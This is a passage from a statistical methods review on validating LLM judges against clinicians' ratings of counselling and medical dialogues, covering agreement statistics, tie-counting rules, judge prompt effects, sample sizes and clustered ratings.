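Many researchers think kappa is at fault here, including De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, who titled a 2013 article *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, makes the same case using clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The paper argues that raters who agree so often should get a high reliability figure. It also repeats Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term can approach 1 when it should never exceed 0.5.

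The same paper uses the Landis and Koch scale to call the 0.757 "substantial" and the 0.565 "moderate". Using one scale for both favours AC1, which tends to be higher on lopsided data. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) points out that kappa and AC1 values can't be compared, and that the scale is inappropriate for AC1.

A better argument against kappa is that it can fall even when the raters' skill stays the same. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) held skill constant across pairs of equally skilled raters and found that the paradox becomes evident once one label applies to more than about 60% of cases. Suppose two raters each label 90% of unsafe sessions and 90% of safe sessions correctly, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.64 if 500 of 1,000 sessions are unsafe, but 0.25 if only 50 are.

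But their flags are now less likely to be correct. With 50 unsafe sessions, each rater flags 45 of them and 95 safe ones, so about two thirds of the flags are false alarms. The lower kappa reflects a real problem for anyone who relies on the flags to find harmful sessions.

AC1 can also hide this kind of weakness. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because they had deliberately built lopsided sets of answer pairs. Two annotators checked 200 pairs that were supposed to be equivalent and agreed on 92% of them, with an AC1 of 0.918. Both called 183 pairs equivalent. At least one annotator gave a different label to each of the other 17, and the two agreed on only one of those. The figures support the claim that most pairs were equivalent, which is what the researchers needed, but they don't show that the annotators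 could identify the exceptions.

Sometimes the data can't show whether raters recognise the rare label. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether six model judges gave the same verdict on a chatbot's reply after it was translated into five other languages. This measures a judge's consistency with itself, not its agreement with clinicians, but the statistics behave the same way. One judge, Command-A, labelled whether each reply was a refusal. For requests for advice or automated decisions, its verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. For requests about violence, crime and similar topics, they matched 95.97% of the time, and alpha was 0.91.

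The chatbot almost never refused the first kind of request, so the judge had hardly any refusals to recognise. An alpha of 0.00 could come from a judge that detects refusals well or from one that can't detect them at all. Another judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave every reply in that set the same safety label in every language, so alpha was undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that a dominant label can deflate alpha, but also that high raw agreement may reflect only that label's frequency.

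In paired comparisons, the way researchers code the labels can create the imbalance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on three sets of general-purpose comparisons. In one set, RewardBench, the standard software always puts the better reply first, so the correct label is "A" for every pair and kappa is zero for every judge, regardless of its accuracy. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

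Researchers who compare real with generated dialogues face the same choice. Suppose clinicians prefer the real dialogue in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge prefers it in all 100. Kappa is 0 if preferences are coded by source ("real" or "generated"), and 0.80 if they are coded by position ("A" or "B") with the order randomized. Coding by source tests whether the judge can pick out the ten pairs in which clinicians preferred the generated dialogue, while coding by position tests whether it usually agrees with the clinicians. Both figures are useful if they are labeled with the coding used.

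If the judge's job is to find harm in the 100 counselling sessions, the kappa of 0.37 reveals its weakness better than the AC1 of 0.93. But a judge that misses unsafe sessions can have the same kappa as one that wrongly flags many safe ones, so a researcher still needs the rates for each label. The same is true with more than two labels, where *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises calculating each category's contribution to kappa separately.

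### Balanced accuracy and the assumption behind it

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers should choose model judges by balanced accuracy. They are concerned with ranking systems by how often they produce some behaviour, such as an unsafe reply. If a generator's true share of unsafe dialogues is $x$, the judge reports a share of

$$y = \text{sensitivity} \times x + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - x)$$

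Subtracting this equation for one generator from the same equation for another gives

$$\Delta y = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \Delta x$$

The term in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and balanced accuracy is J put on a scale from 0 to 1: (J + 1) / 2. The judge in the first table has a J of 0.37. Given two generators with 5% and 15% unsafe dialogues, it would report about 5.0% and 8.7%, shrinking a gap of 10 points to 3.7. (J equals kappa here because clinicians and judge flagged the same number of sessions. In general the two differ.)

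The choice of statistic can change which judge looks better. In one published example, 83 of 1,000 replies broke the rules. One judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while a more cautious judge caught 47 and raised 69. The cautious judge scores higher on raw agreement (90% to 85%) and on kappa calculated from the published counts (0.42 to 0.38). The judge that caught more scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

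Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges ranking five systems. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked the systems best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement. They didn't include kappa in the simulation, so they support their case against it only with argument.

A judge with a larger J doesn't always separate two generators more reliably, because J ignores random error. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 replies had the fault. The first judge caught 50 and raised 20 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.61. The second caught 40 with no false alarms, for 0.60. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better. Suppose both judges then rate 1,000 dialogues from each of two generators, with true unsafe rates of 5% and 15%. The first judge's ratings would show a gap of about 2.3 points with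 a standard error of 0.95. The second judge's would show a gap of 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.62, so the second judge would separate the generators more reliably despite its lower balanced accuracy.

Collot and colleagues set kappa aside partly because they consider correcting for chance irrelevant "when the ground truth is known". The more serious difficulty for clinical work is that clinicians who rate counselling sessions often disagree, so their labels are not a known ground truth.

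Balanced accuracy is unaffected by how rare a label is only if the reference labels are right. Suppose the two raters who each correctly rate 90% of unsafe sessions and 90% of safe ones are a clinician and a model judge. The judge's balanced accuracy against the truth is 0.90 whether unsafe sessions are common or rare, but against the clinician's labels it falls from 0.82 when half the sessions are unsafe to 0.63 when 5% are. At 5%, the clinician flags 140 of 1,000 sessions, mostly by mistake, and the judge flags only 50 of those 140.

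Having several clinicians review every session that either the judge or a first clinician flagged would remove many of those mistakes. If the reference is still doubtful, a measure that treats both raters alike is more appropriate. In the first table, the clinicians and the judge gave ten "unsafe" labels in total. Four of these, two from each, were for sessions that the other also flagged, so agreement on "unsafe" is 40%. The same calculation for "safe" gives 184 of 190, or 96.8%.

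Collot and colleagues add that using J assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate for every system it compares. A judge that is more lenient towards one system would distort the ranking, whatever the judge's balanced accuracy.

### Scales with crowded top scores

Numerical scales have the same problem when nearly every dialogue gets top marks. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two vascular surgeons rated 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions about vascular disease and surgery. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with clinical guidelines and gave the same score to 98.2% of the answers. Their weighted kappa was 0.491, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 1.000, which ranges from no agreement beyond chance to perfect agreement. After a senior surgeon settled the differences,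 107 answers had the top score and three had a 1.

These figures fit a pattern in which each surgeon marked down two answers, only one of which was marked down by both. In that case, kappa depends on that one shared answer and would be about −0.01 without it. The interval is wide for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing 110 pairs of ratings at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time. More than a third of such draws would leave out the shared answer.

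The surgeons were careful raters, but the guideline scale gave them little to distinguish. On a five-point scale of overall quality, they gave the same score less often, 93.6% of the time, but their weighted kappa was 0.829 because the answers' scores varied more. On DISCERN, a questionnaire about the quality of health information with totals from 16 to 80, their ICC was 0.940. A model judge that gave all 110 answers full marks on the guideline scale would have matched 97.3% of the final scores. Zhong and colleagues rightly say that scores so clustered near the top can't show whether the answers were safe.

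The ICC also falls when the dialogues differ less from one another, even if the rater is just as precise. Suppose the random error in a clinician's scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the dialogues' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the ICC for a single rater is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25) = 0.14.

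Some very low agreement figures from emergency medicine may be partly due to similarity among the dialogues. Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, asked eight clinicians to judge chatbot answers to 15 questions about when to seek emergency care. Most ratings were favourable, from 65% for completeness to 79% for clarity. The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) were 0.021 for completeness, −0.175 for empathy, −0.180 for clarity and 0.054 for length. For these ratings, the clinicians judged three chatbots' answers to each question as a set, which probably evened out differences between good and bad answers.

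An ICC estimate turns negative when the questions' average scores differ less than we would expect from the raters' random errors alone. This can easily happen with 15 questions of similar quality, so a negative ICC need not mean that clinicians systematically contradicted each other.

Gerhardinger and colleagues suggest other explanations, that the clinicians understood empathy and clarity differently and that the small panel and coarse scale made the estimates unstable. They are probably at least partly right. Between 21% and 35% of the ratings were not favourable, so the clinicians used more than the top of the scale. With ICCs this low, most of that variation must have come from the clinicians rather than the questions. The vascular surgeons, by contrast, hardly disagreed.

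The average distance between two raters' scores would help separate such cases, because it doesn't depend on how varied the dialogues are. It would be close to zero for the surgeons on the guideline scale and clearly larger for the emergency clinicians. But neither a small average distance nor a high AC2 (a version of AC1 for ordered scales) shows that a rater could recognise a bad dialogue. Only a sample that contains some bad dialogues can test that.

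### Three ways to count ties

Crowded scores also produce ties, which is why separate scoring left GPT-5 with so many of them in Landesberg's test. Raters can also declare a tie directly, and clinicians and models may do so at very different rates. Suppose both compare 100 pairs, each with one real and one generated dialogue:

| | Real better | Generated better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 45 | 25 | 30 |
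| Model judge | 40 | 55 | 5 |

If the researcher drops ties, clinicians prefer the real dialogue in 45 of 70 pairs (64%), and the model prefers it in 40 of 95 (42%). If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the figures are 60% and 42.5%. If ties are a separate category, the shares for real dialogue are much closer, at 45% and 40%, and the main difference is that the model prefers the generated dialogue far more often and hardly ever rates a pair as tied.

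Dropping ties makes a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose clinicians called 90 pairs ties, preferred the real dialogue in nine and preferred the generated one in one. The real dialogue's share would be 90% with ties dropped, but 54% with each tie counted as half a vote for each side. Dropping ties also leaves the clinicians' and the model's percentages describing different sets of pairs, because they don't tie on the same ones.

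The different tie rates limit how often the clinicians and the model can agree. They can agree on "real" in at most 40 pairs, on "generated" in at most 25, and on a tie in at most five. If ties count as a category, exact agreement can't exceed 70%, and kappa can't exceed 0.55. A model judge might side with clinicians whenever they have a preference and still fall short of a kappa of 0.60.

The actual agreement depends on which pairs each of them chose. The totals above would fit this table, among others:

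| | Model: real | Model: generated | Model: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: real | 30 | 14 | 1 |
| Clinicians: generated | 3 | 21 | 1 |
| Clinicians: tie | 7 | 20 | 3 |

Here is the agreement under four tie rules:

| Tie rule | Pairs counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie as a third category | 100 | 54% | 0.31 |
| Half credit when only one side ties | 100 | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Drop the clinicians' ties, count the model's as errors | 70 | 73% | 0.48 |
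| Drop every pair with a tie | 68 | 75% | 0.50 |

A researcher could truthfully report either 54% or 75%. The full table also shows that in the 30 pairs clinicians found equal, the model preferred the generated dialogue 20 times and the real one seven times. Neither percentage shows this pattern, and dropping ties would remove these pairs.

The main result in *Reliability without Validity*, a large gap between raw agreement and kappa, is probably due in large part to the two statistics treating ties differently. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot replies, raw agreement with human verdicts was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for all 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for three balanced labels, but correcting 0.849 for that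 much chance agreement only lowers it to 0.77. Their raw agreement leaves out pairs that humans rated as ties, while their kappa appears to include ties as a third label. With ties included, a kappa of 0.511 would correspond to a raw agreement of about 67%. Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure is sound, but the gap is a poor estimate of how much chance inflates agreement.

Some ties come from the procedure. Han and Kim's rule turns conflicting verdicts into a tie, so a judge that is sensitive to order gets more ties. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was almost perfectly consistent (reliability 0.992) when it saw the same MT-Bench pairs again in the same order. But when the order was reversed, it changed its verdict on 19% of those pairs and on 37% of the pairs in a harder set. Han and Kim's rule would count all of these changed verdicts as ties,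 although the model had expressed a preference each time.

### Judges told to ignore style

The wording of the prompt also affects how often a judge calls a tie. Researchers often tell judges to ignore formatting, length and polish, because these can sway models. Zhao and colleagues tested what else such instructions do, using pairs of answers to factual questions rather than clinical dialogue. In each pair, one answer had source labels and other signs of citation, and the other was plain.

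A tie was the right verdict when the two answers had the same content. When simply instructed to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. When strictly instructed to disregard presentation, all three models rated every comparison a tie.

The researchers then built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the plain answer gave its full reasoning and the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs and called a tie in the other nine. The judges compared the same pairs under five increasingly strict prompts. This is how often each called a tie:

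| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 0% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Ignore citation style, length and polish | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Judge correctness first, then completeness of support | 1% | 28.5% | 21% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 98% | 89% | 85% |

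The last row is hardly surprising, since that prompt told the judges to disregard differences in reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a stress test. The row above it is more worrying because that prompt explicitly allowed judges to prefer the answer with more complete support, yet Claude still called a tie in more than a quarter of comparisons. Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs, but only about five of those were among the nine that the annotators had tied.

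A higher tie rate can be appropriate. In another 100 pairs, where the plain answer was only slightly more specific, at least one annotator called a tie in 96. Under the plain instruction, GPT-5.5 preferred the weaker answer with citations in half of the comparisons. The stricter prompts corrected this by moving nearly all of its verdicts to ties. A model's tie rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians tie on the same pairs.

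Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the task into two steps. The judge first reduced both answers to records of their claims, reasoning and missing support, without any source labels, and then compared the records. The three models chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons. The two steps cost five to six times as much as a single prompt. Because the records already listed missing support, the judge may have partly evaluated the answers in the first step.

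The bias also affected rankings that gave half credit for ties. When GPT-5.5 compared four kinds of answer under the plain instruction, full answers with citations scored 98.2% and full answers without them 66.6%. With the two-step method, the scores were 83.2% and 83.0%.

Telling a judge to ignore style is especially risky for counselling sessions, because clinicians rate a counsellor's tone and timing as well as the advice. The judge might score a warm reply and a curt one as equal if they give the same advice. Researchers who add such an instruction should take pairs for which clinicians have a clear preference and compare the judge's tie rate with the clinicians', both before and after adding it.

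### What to report

A study should publish the full table of clinicians' labels against the model's. For the 100 counselling sessions, this table has four numbers, and readers can use them to calculate every statistic in this section. If the ratings are scores, the study should publish a grid of clinician scores against model scores, which also shows whether both gave nearly everything a top score. It should also publish the same tables comparing clinicians with each other.

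A study should next report the rates for each label. If the clinicians' labels are reliable enough to serve as a reference, these are sensitivity and specificity, with balanced accuracy as a summary if the aim is to compare generators. Otherwise, separate agreement rates for "unsafe" and "safe" are a safer choice. Kappa, alpha or AC1 can accompany these rates, but none of the three should be reported alone. The study should choose its main statistic before seeing which one is highest.

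A study that uses pairwise comparisons should report how often the clinicians and the model each produced ties, and how it counted them. It should also say whether a tie means that the rater chose "tie", gave both items equal scores, or gave conflicting verdicts when the pair was shown in both orders. Every statistic in a table should use the same rule for counting ties. Tests of whether a model may replace a clinician have their own tie rules, which the study should also report.

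Every figure also needs a confidence interval, especially the one for the rare label. The judge that found two of five unsafe sessions has a sensitivity of 40%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 77%. Only more unsafe sessions can narrow that interval, because sensitivity doesn't depend on the safe ones.

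## How many dialogues and how many clinicians a comparison needs

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers often check a model judge on a few dozen dialogues. They seldom justify the number, as Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*.

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) had 11 psychotherapists rate ten pairs of replies to clients, each with one reply from a language model and one from a human therapist. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) used 18 simulated Japanese counselling sessions. *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations between ambulance crews and patients, and one emergency medical professional checked 43 scenarios. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations with 49 patients about to leave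 hospital. CoRPS-Dial has 50 real and 50 generated dialogues.

The table below shows how uncertain a raw agreement of about 80% would be at each sample size. Only 39 of 49 corresponds to a figure that a study reported.

| Study | Rated by clinicians | Agreement near 80% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamber and colleagues | 10 pairs of replies | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | 18 sessions | 14 of 18 | 55% to 91% |
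| Vu and colleagues | 35 sessions | 28 of 35 | 64% to 90% |
| Ge and colleagues | 43 scenarios | 34 of 43 | 65% to 89% |
| Yao and colleagues | 49 cases | 39 of 49 | 66% to 89% |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 90 conversations | 72 of 90 | 71% to 87% |
| CoRPS-Dial | 100 dialogues | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better in small samples than the familiar "plus or minus two standard errors". For an observed share $p$ of $n$ dialogues, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

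$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Much larger studies exist, such as *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which has 70,000 ratings on seven attributes, with three psychiatrically trained experts as the human judges. But the ratings cover only 1,000 one-turn conversations, or 70 ratings per conversation.

### What 49 cases can show

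In *DischargeSim*, one language model plays a clinician who explains a patient's medicines, follow-up appointments and warning signs, and another plays the patient. A nurse and a physician each compared two versions of every case and picked the better one. They agreed 85.7% of the time (kappa 0.715). The model judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the experts 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.591). Yao and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for experts at scale.

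If each case counts once, the clinicians matched each other on 42 cases and the judge matched them on 39. The 95% intervals for agreement are 73% to 93% for the clinicians and 66% to 89% for the judge. The two options were chosen about equally often, so chance agreement was close to 0.50, and the intervals correspond to kappas of about 0.47 to 0.86 for the clinicians and 0.33 to 0.77 for the judge. On the Landis and Koch scale, the judge's agreement could be anywhere from "fair" to "substantial".

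Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the judge is worse, because both figures come from the same cases. The right comparison uses only the cases where one pairing agreed and the other didn't. The evidence for a difference is strongest if there were just three such cases, all in the clinicians' favour. But if there were no real difference, three results in the same direction would still have a probability of 0.25, the same as getting all heads or all tails in three coin tosses. Any other split with a gap of three is weaker evidence.

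The study doesn't show that the judge is as good as a clinician, either. If there were 13 such cases, eight in the clinicians' favour and five in the judge's, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 8 points in the judge's favour to 20 points in the clinicians'.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

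cases, where $d$ is the share of cases on which one pairing agrees and the other doesn't. With $d$ = 13/49 and a gap of six points, this comes to about 580.

The number is high because the width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the width takes four times as many cases. At 79.6% agreement, the interval is 22 points wide with 49 cases, 11 points with 196 and a little under 6 with 784.

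*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* shows the same pattern when it recalculates agreement among clinicians after every 30 conversations. The 95% interval for Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 wide after 30 conversations, 0.13 after 60 and 0.11 after 90. Starting from 0.18, the square-root rule predicts 0.13 and 0.10 for the last two. The estimate of alpha changed little, from 0.81 to 0.77.

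### Sample sizes for kappa and the ICC

For kappa, the required number also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters both apply the label "unsafe" to a share $p$ of dialogues. In large samples, the variance of the estimated kappa is about $V/n$, with

$$V = (1-\kappa)\left[(1-\kappa)(1-2\kappa) + \frac{\kappa(2-\kappa)}{2p(1-p)}\right]$$

When the labels are evenly split, $V$ is $1 - \kappa^2$. To estimate kappa to within $\pm h$, a researcher needs about $(1.96/h)^2 V$ dialogues.

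Often the aim is to show that kappa exceeds some minimum $\kappa_0$. If the researcher expects a true value of $\kappa_1$ and wants an 80% chance of success in a one-sided test, the number is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{V_0} + 0.84\sqrt{V_1}}{\kappa_1 - \kappa_0}\right)^2$$

where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the values of $V$ at the two kappas. Cantor published a sample-size method of this kind in 1996, and *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses it to plan a check of a model that judges whether chatbots yield to users' false medical claims.

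| Share labelled "unsafe" | Dialogues to estimate a kappa of 0.60 to within 0.10 | Dialogues to show kappa is above 0.60 if it is really 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 246 | 156 |
| 20% | 391 | 249 |
| 10% | 705 | 449 |
| 5% | 1,346 | 858 |

None of the studies in the first table is large enough for even the top row, but they can still reveal very large effects. Kiuchi and colleagues needed only 18 sessions to show that all four of their model judges scored overall quality too high, because the gap was more than one point on a five-point scale.

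For the ICC of a single rater, with $k$ raters scoring every dialogue, the corresponding variance is

$$V = \frac{2(1-\rho)^2\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right]^2}{k(k-1)}$$

With one model and one clinician reference, $k$ is 2 and $V$ simplifies to $(1-\rho^2)^2$. Estimating an ICC of 0.60 to within 0.10 then takes about 157 dialogues.

Unell, Dullerud and colleagues (2025) derived a more cautious figure for this comparison between human and model in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*. They used a Chernoff bound, a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a large error. If an estimate is normally distributed with variance $V/n$, the probability of missing the true value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2V}$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, a study needs

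$$n \geq \frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For the same ICC of 0.60, an error of 0.10 and a 5% risk, a bound of this form gives 302 dialogues, nearly twice as many as the usual approximation.

For this guarantee, however, Unell and colleagues assume normally distributed scores, an ICC that is not close to 1, and enough texts for the estimated ICC to be roughly normal. Scores crowded at the top of a scale are not normally distributed, and 20 texts may be too few for the last assumption. The formula also requires a guess at the ICC that the study is meant to measure, so it is sensible to try several values and plan for the largest sample size they give.

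The same group later developed *Metric Match*, a method intended to reduce the number of expert ratings needed. Several models other than the judge first score every text, at low cost. A program then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the experts can rate, and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on all the texts. The experts rate only that subset.

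The researchers tested this on 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 texts. On average, the estimated agreement was 18.7% closer to the true value than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer ratings for the same accuracy. In one medical dataset, 25 ratings gave the same accuracy as 50 with random selection, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes per rating and $500 an hour.

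In individual trials, the method beat random selection only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 texts the rate was close to half. It isn't designed to give an unbiased estimate, and it works only if subsets that are typical for agreement between models are also typical for agreement with experts. It is useful for discarding a bad judge early, but a random sample is safer for the figure a study will publish.

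### Rare harms and enriched samples

A study that measures sensitivity should base its sample size on the number of unsafe dialogues. If 5% of dialogues are unsafe, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 unsafe ones, but could by chance contain only 12. A judge that catches 16 of 20 has a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 92%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take about 60 unsafe dialogues, and clinicians would have to read about 1,200 dialogues to find them.

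Enriched sampling reduces the number of dialogues clinicians need to read. The researcher deliberately gives them more of the dialogues that are likely to be unsafe, then corrects for this by weighting each dialogue by the inverse of its probability of selection. A dialogue with a one in ten chance of being picked therefore counts as ten. As Kim explains, these weights are reliable because the researcher sets the probabilities. Dialogues that someone picked because they looked interesting have no such weights, and no weighting can represent a group that had no chance of selection.

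Suppose a model judge flags 100 of 2,000 generated sessions. Clinicians read all 100, plus 200 drawn at random from the 1,900 that the judge passed:

| | Sessions | Read by clinicians | Found unsafe | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by judge | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Passed by judge | 1,900 | 200 | 4 | 9.5 | 38 |

Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 60 of 64 unsafe sessions (94%), but with weights the figure is 60 of 98 (61%). Weighting the passed sessions properly also raises raw agreement from 85% to 96% and lowers kappa from 0.64 to 0.59.

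In this design, the estimate of 38 missed sessions depends on just four that clinicians found. The true number could be between about 15 and 96, so sensitivity could be between 38% and 80%. A plain random sample of 300 would contain about 15 unsafe sessions, and the judge would catch about nine of them, which gives a similar interval for sensitivity, 36% to 80%. Reading every flagged session improves the estimate of how many flags are false alarms, but it hardly helps to find the unsafe sessions the judge misses.

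Enriching the sample by something other than the judge's own verdict works better. For generated sessions, the researcher often knows from the prompt which clients were supposed to mention suicide. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 clients were prompted to mention it, and 80 of their sessions are unsafe, compared with 16 of the other 1,600. Reading 200 sessions from the first group and 100 from the second should turn up about 41 unsafe ones, compared with about 14 in a random 300.

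Forty of the 41 sessions would have a weight of 2, and the other would have a weight of 16. If the judge missed that session, its estimated sensitivity would drop by 17 percentage points. Because of the unequal weights, the 41 sessions give only about as much precision as 22 randomly drawn ones, though that is still more than 14.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the researchers wrote simulated users with a range of suicide risk. The clinician consensus contained 106 verdicts of "high potential for harm", and the four model judges each caught between 82 and 90 of them. If the verdicts were independent, the interval for the share caught would be 69% to 84% for the weakest judge and 77% to 90% for the strongest. The real uncertainty is larger because the verdicts came from only 90 conversations, each rated on five dimensions.

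*EMSDialog* also has one scenario for each of its 43 diagnoses, although the underlying ambulance records include 547 cases of respiratory distress and seven allergic reactions. This covers a wide range of emergencies, but an unweighted average gives rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones. Weighting by frequency could correct that, but the result would then depend heavily on a few scenarios. One scenario per diagnosis is also too few to measure how much quality varies within a diagnosis.

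### Why five ratings of one dialogue are not five observations

If one clinician finds a counselling session poor, the next will probably find it poor as well. A second rating of the same session therefore adds less information than a rating of a new one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of an average of $m$ ratings from one such cluster:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

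Here $\rho$ is the correlation between ratings in the cluster. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, five ratings of one session have a design effect of 3 and are equivalent to 1.67 independent ratings. A hundred ratings would be equivalent to 1.98, and the total would stay below 2 however many clinicians rated the session.

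Kiuchi and colleagues collected 162 expert ratings of each outcome, an average of nine for each of 18 sessions. If ratings of the same session had a correlation of 0.5, all 162 would estimate average quality about as precisely as 32 independent ratings. The researchers describe them as repeated ratings of the same sessions and calculated the intervals for their judges' errors from whole transcripts.

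Dialogues can also cluster by their source material. *Why LLMs Give In* has 480 items in its check, but they come from about ten medical questions, with an average of 48 items each. Its sample-size calculation includes the design effect. If items from the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, the 480 items would give as much information as 84 independent ones.

*EMSDialog* has the same problem at a finer scale. The emergency professional scored and ranked whole dialogues, and answered yes-or-no questions about every utterance, such as whether it sounded natural and whether it was safe. On whole dialogues, Qwen3-235B, the better of two model judges, had a rank correlation with the professional of 0.634 for logical structure and 0.685 for ranking. On utterances, its agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.580 for realism to 0.784 for safety.

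The dialogues average 114 utterances, so 43 of them contain about 4,900. If ratings within a dialogue had a correlation of even 0.05, those 4,900 would provide only as much information as about 740 independent utterances. With 43 independent scenarios, a correlation of 0.634 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.79. That interval includes the 0.598 of Llama-3.3-70B, the other judge, whose slightly lower scores on all six measures Ge and colleagues take as a sign of slightly weaker alignment. The study also had only one human rater, so it can't show whether a second professional would have agreed with the first more closely than the models did. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their expert check was small.

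Adding more runs or more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same correction to the errors of nine model judges on a language-classification task. The average correlation of 0.44 between their errors reduces the nine votes to the equivalent of two independent votes.

A common way to get a realistic confidence interval is to bootstrap, or resample, whole dialogues instead of single ratings. Each dialogue drawn keeps all its ratings, from every clinician and model on every criterion. The comparison is recalculated for each of several thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

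If the 79.6% in *DischargeSim* pooled verdicts on all five criteria, it would describe 245 verdicts on 49 cases. Treating those verdicts as independent would give an interval of 74% to 84%, half as wide as the interval for 49 cases. But verdicts on criteria such as empathy and overall preference tend to be correlated, so the correct interval is probably much closer to the wider one.

Resampling should use the largest unit that the dialogues share. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* resampled conversations, but its 90 conversations came from only ten user profiles, each used nine times. A judge that misreads one profile may misread it in all nine conversations. Resampling profiles would account for this, although ten profiles are too few for a dependable result.

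Resampling is unreliable in small studies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against using such bootstrap intervals at that size. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A simple alternative for a study of 18 or 35 sessions is to reduce each session to one number, such as the model's score minus the clinicians' average, and calculate an ordinary t interval from those numbers. For labels, a researcher can calculate a Wilson interval from one verdict per session.

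### More clinicians or more dialogues

With a fixed budget, the better choice depends on what the study needs to estimate. Suppose every clinician rates every dialogue. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk}$$

for $n$ dialogues and $k$ clinicians, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variation between dialogues, $\sigma_c^2$ the variation in how strict clinicians are, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining noise. More dialogues do nothing to the middle term. If both clinicians happen to be lenient, the average will be too high even after a thousand dialogues.

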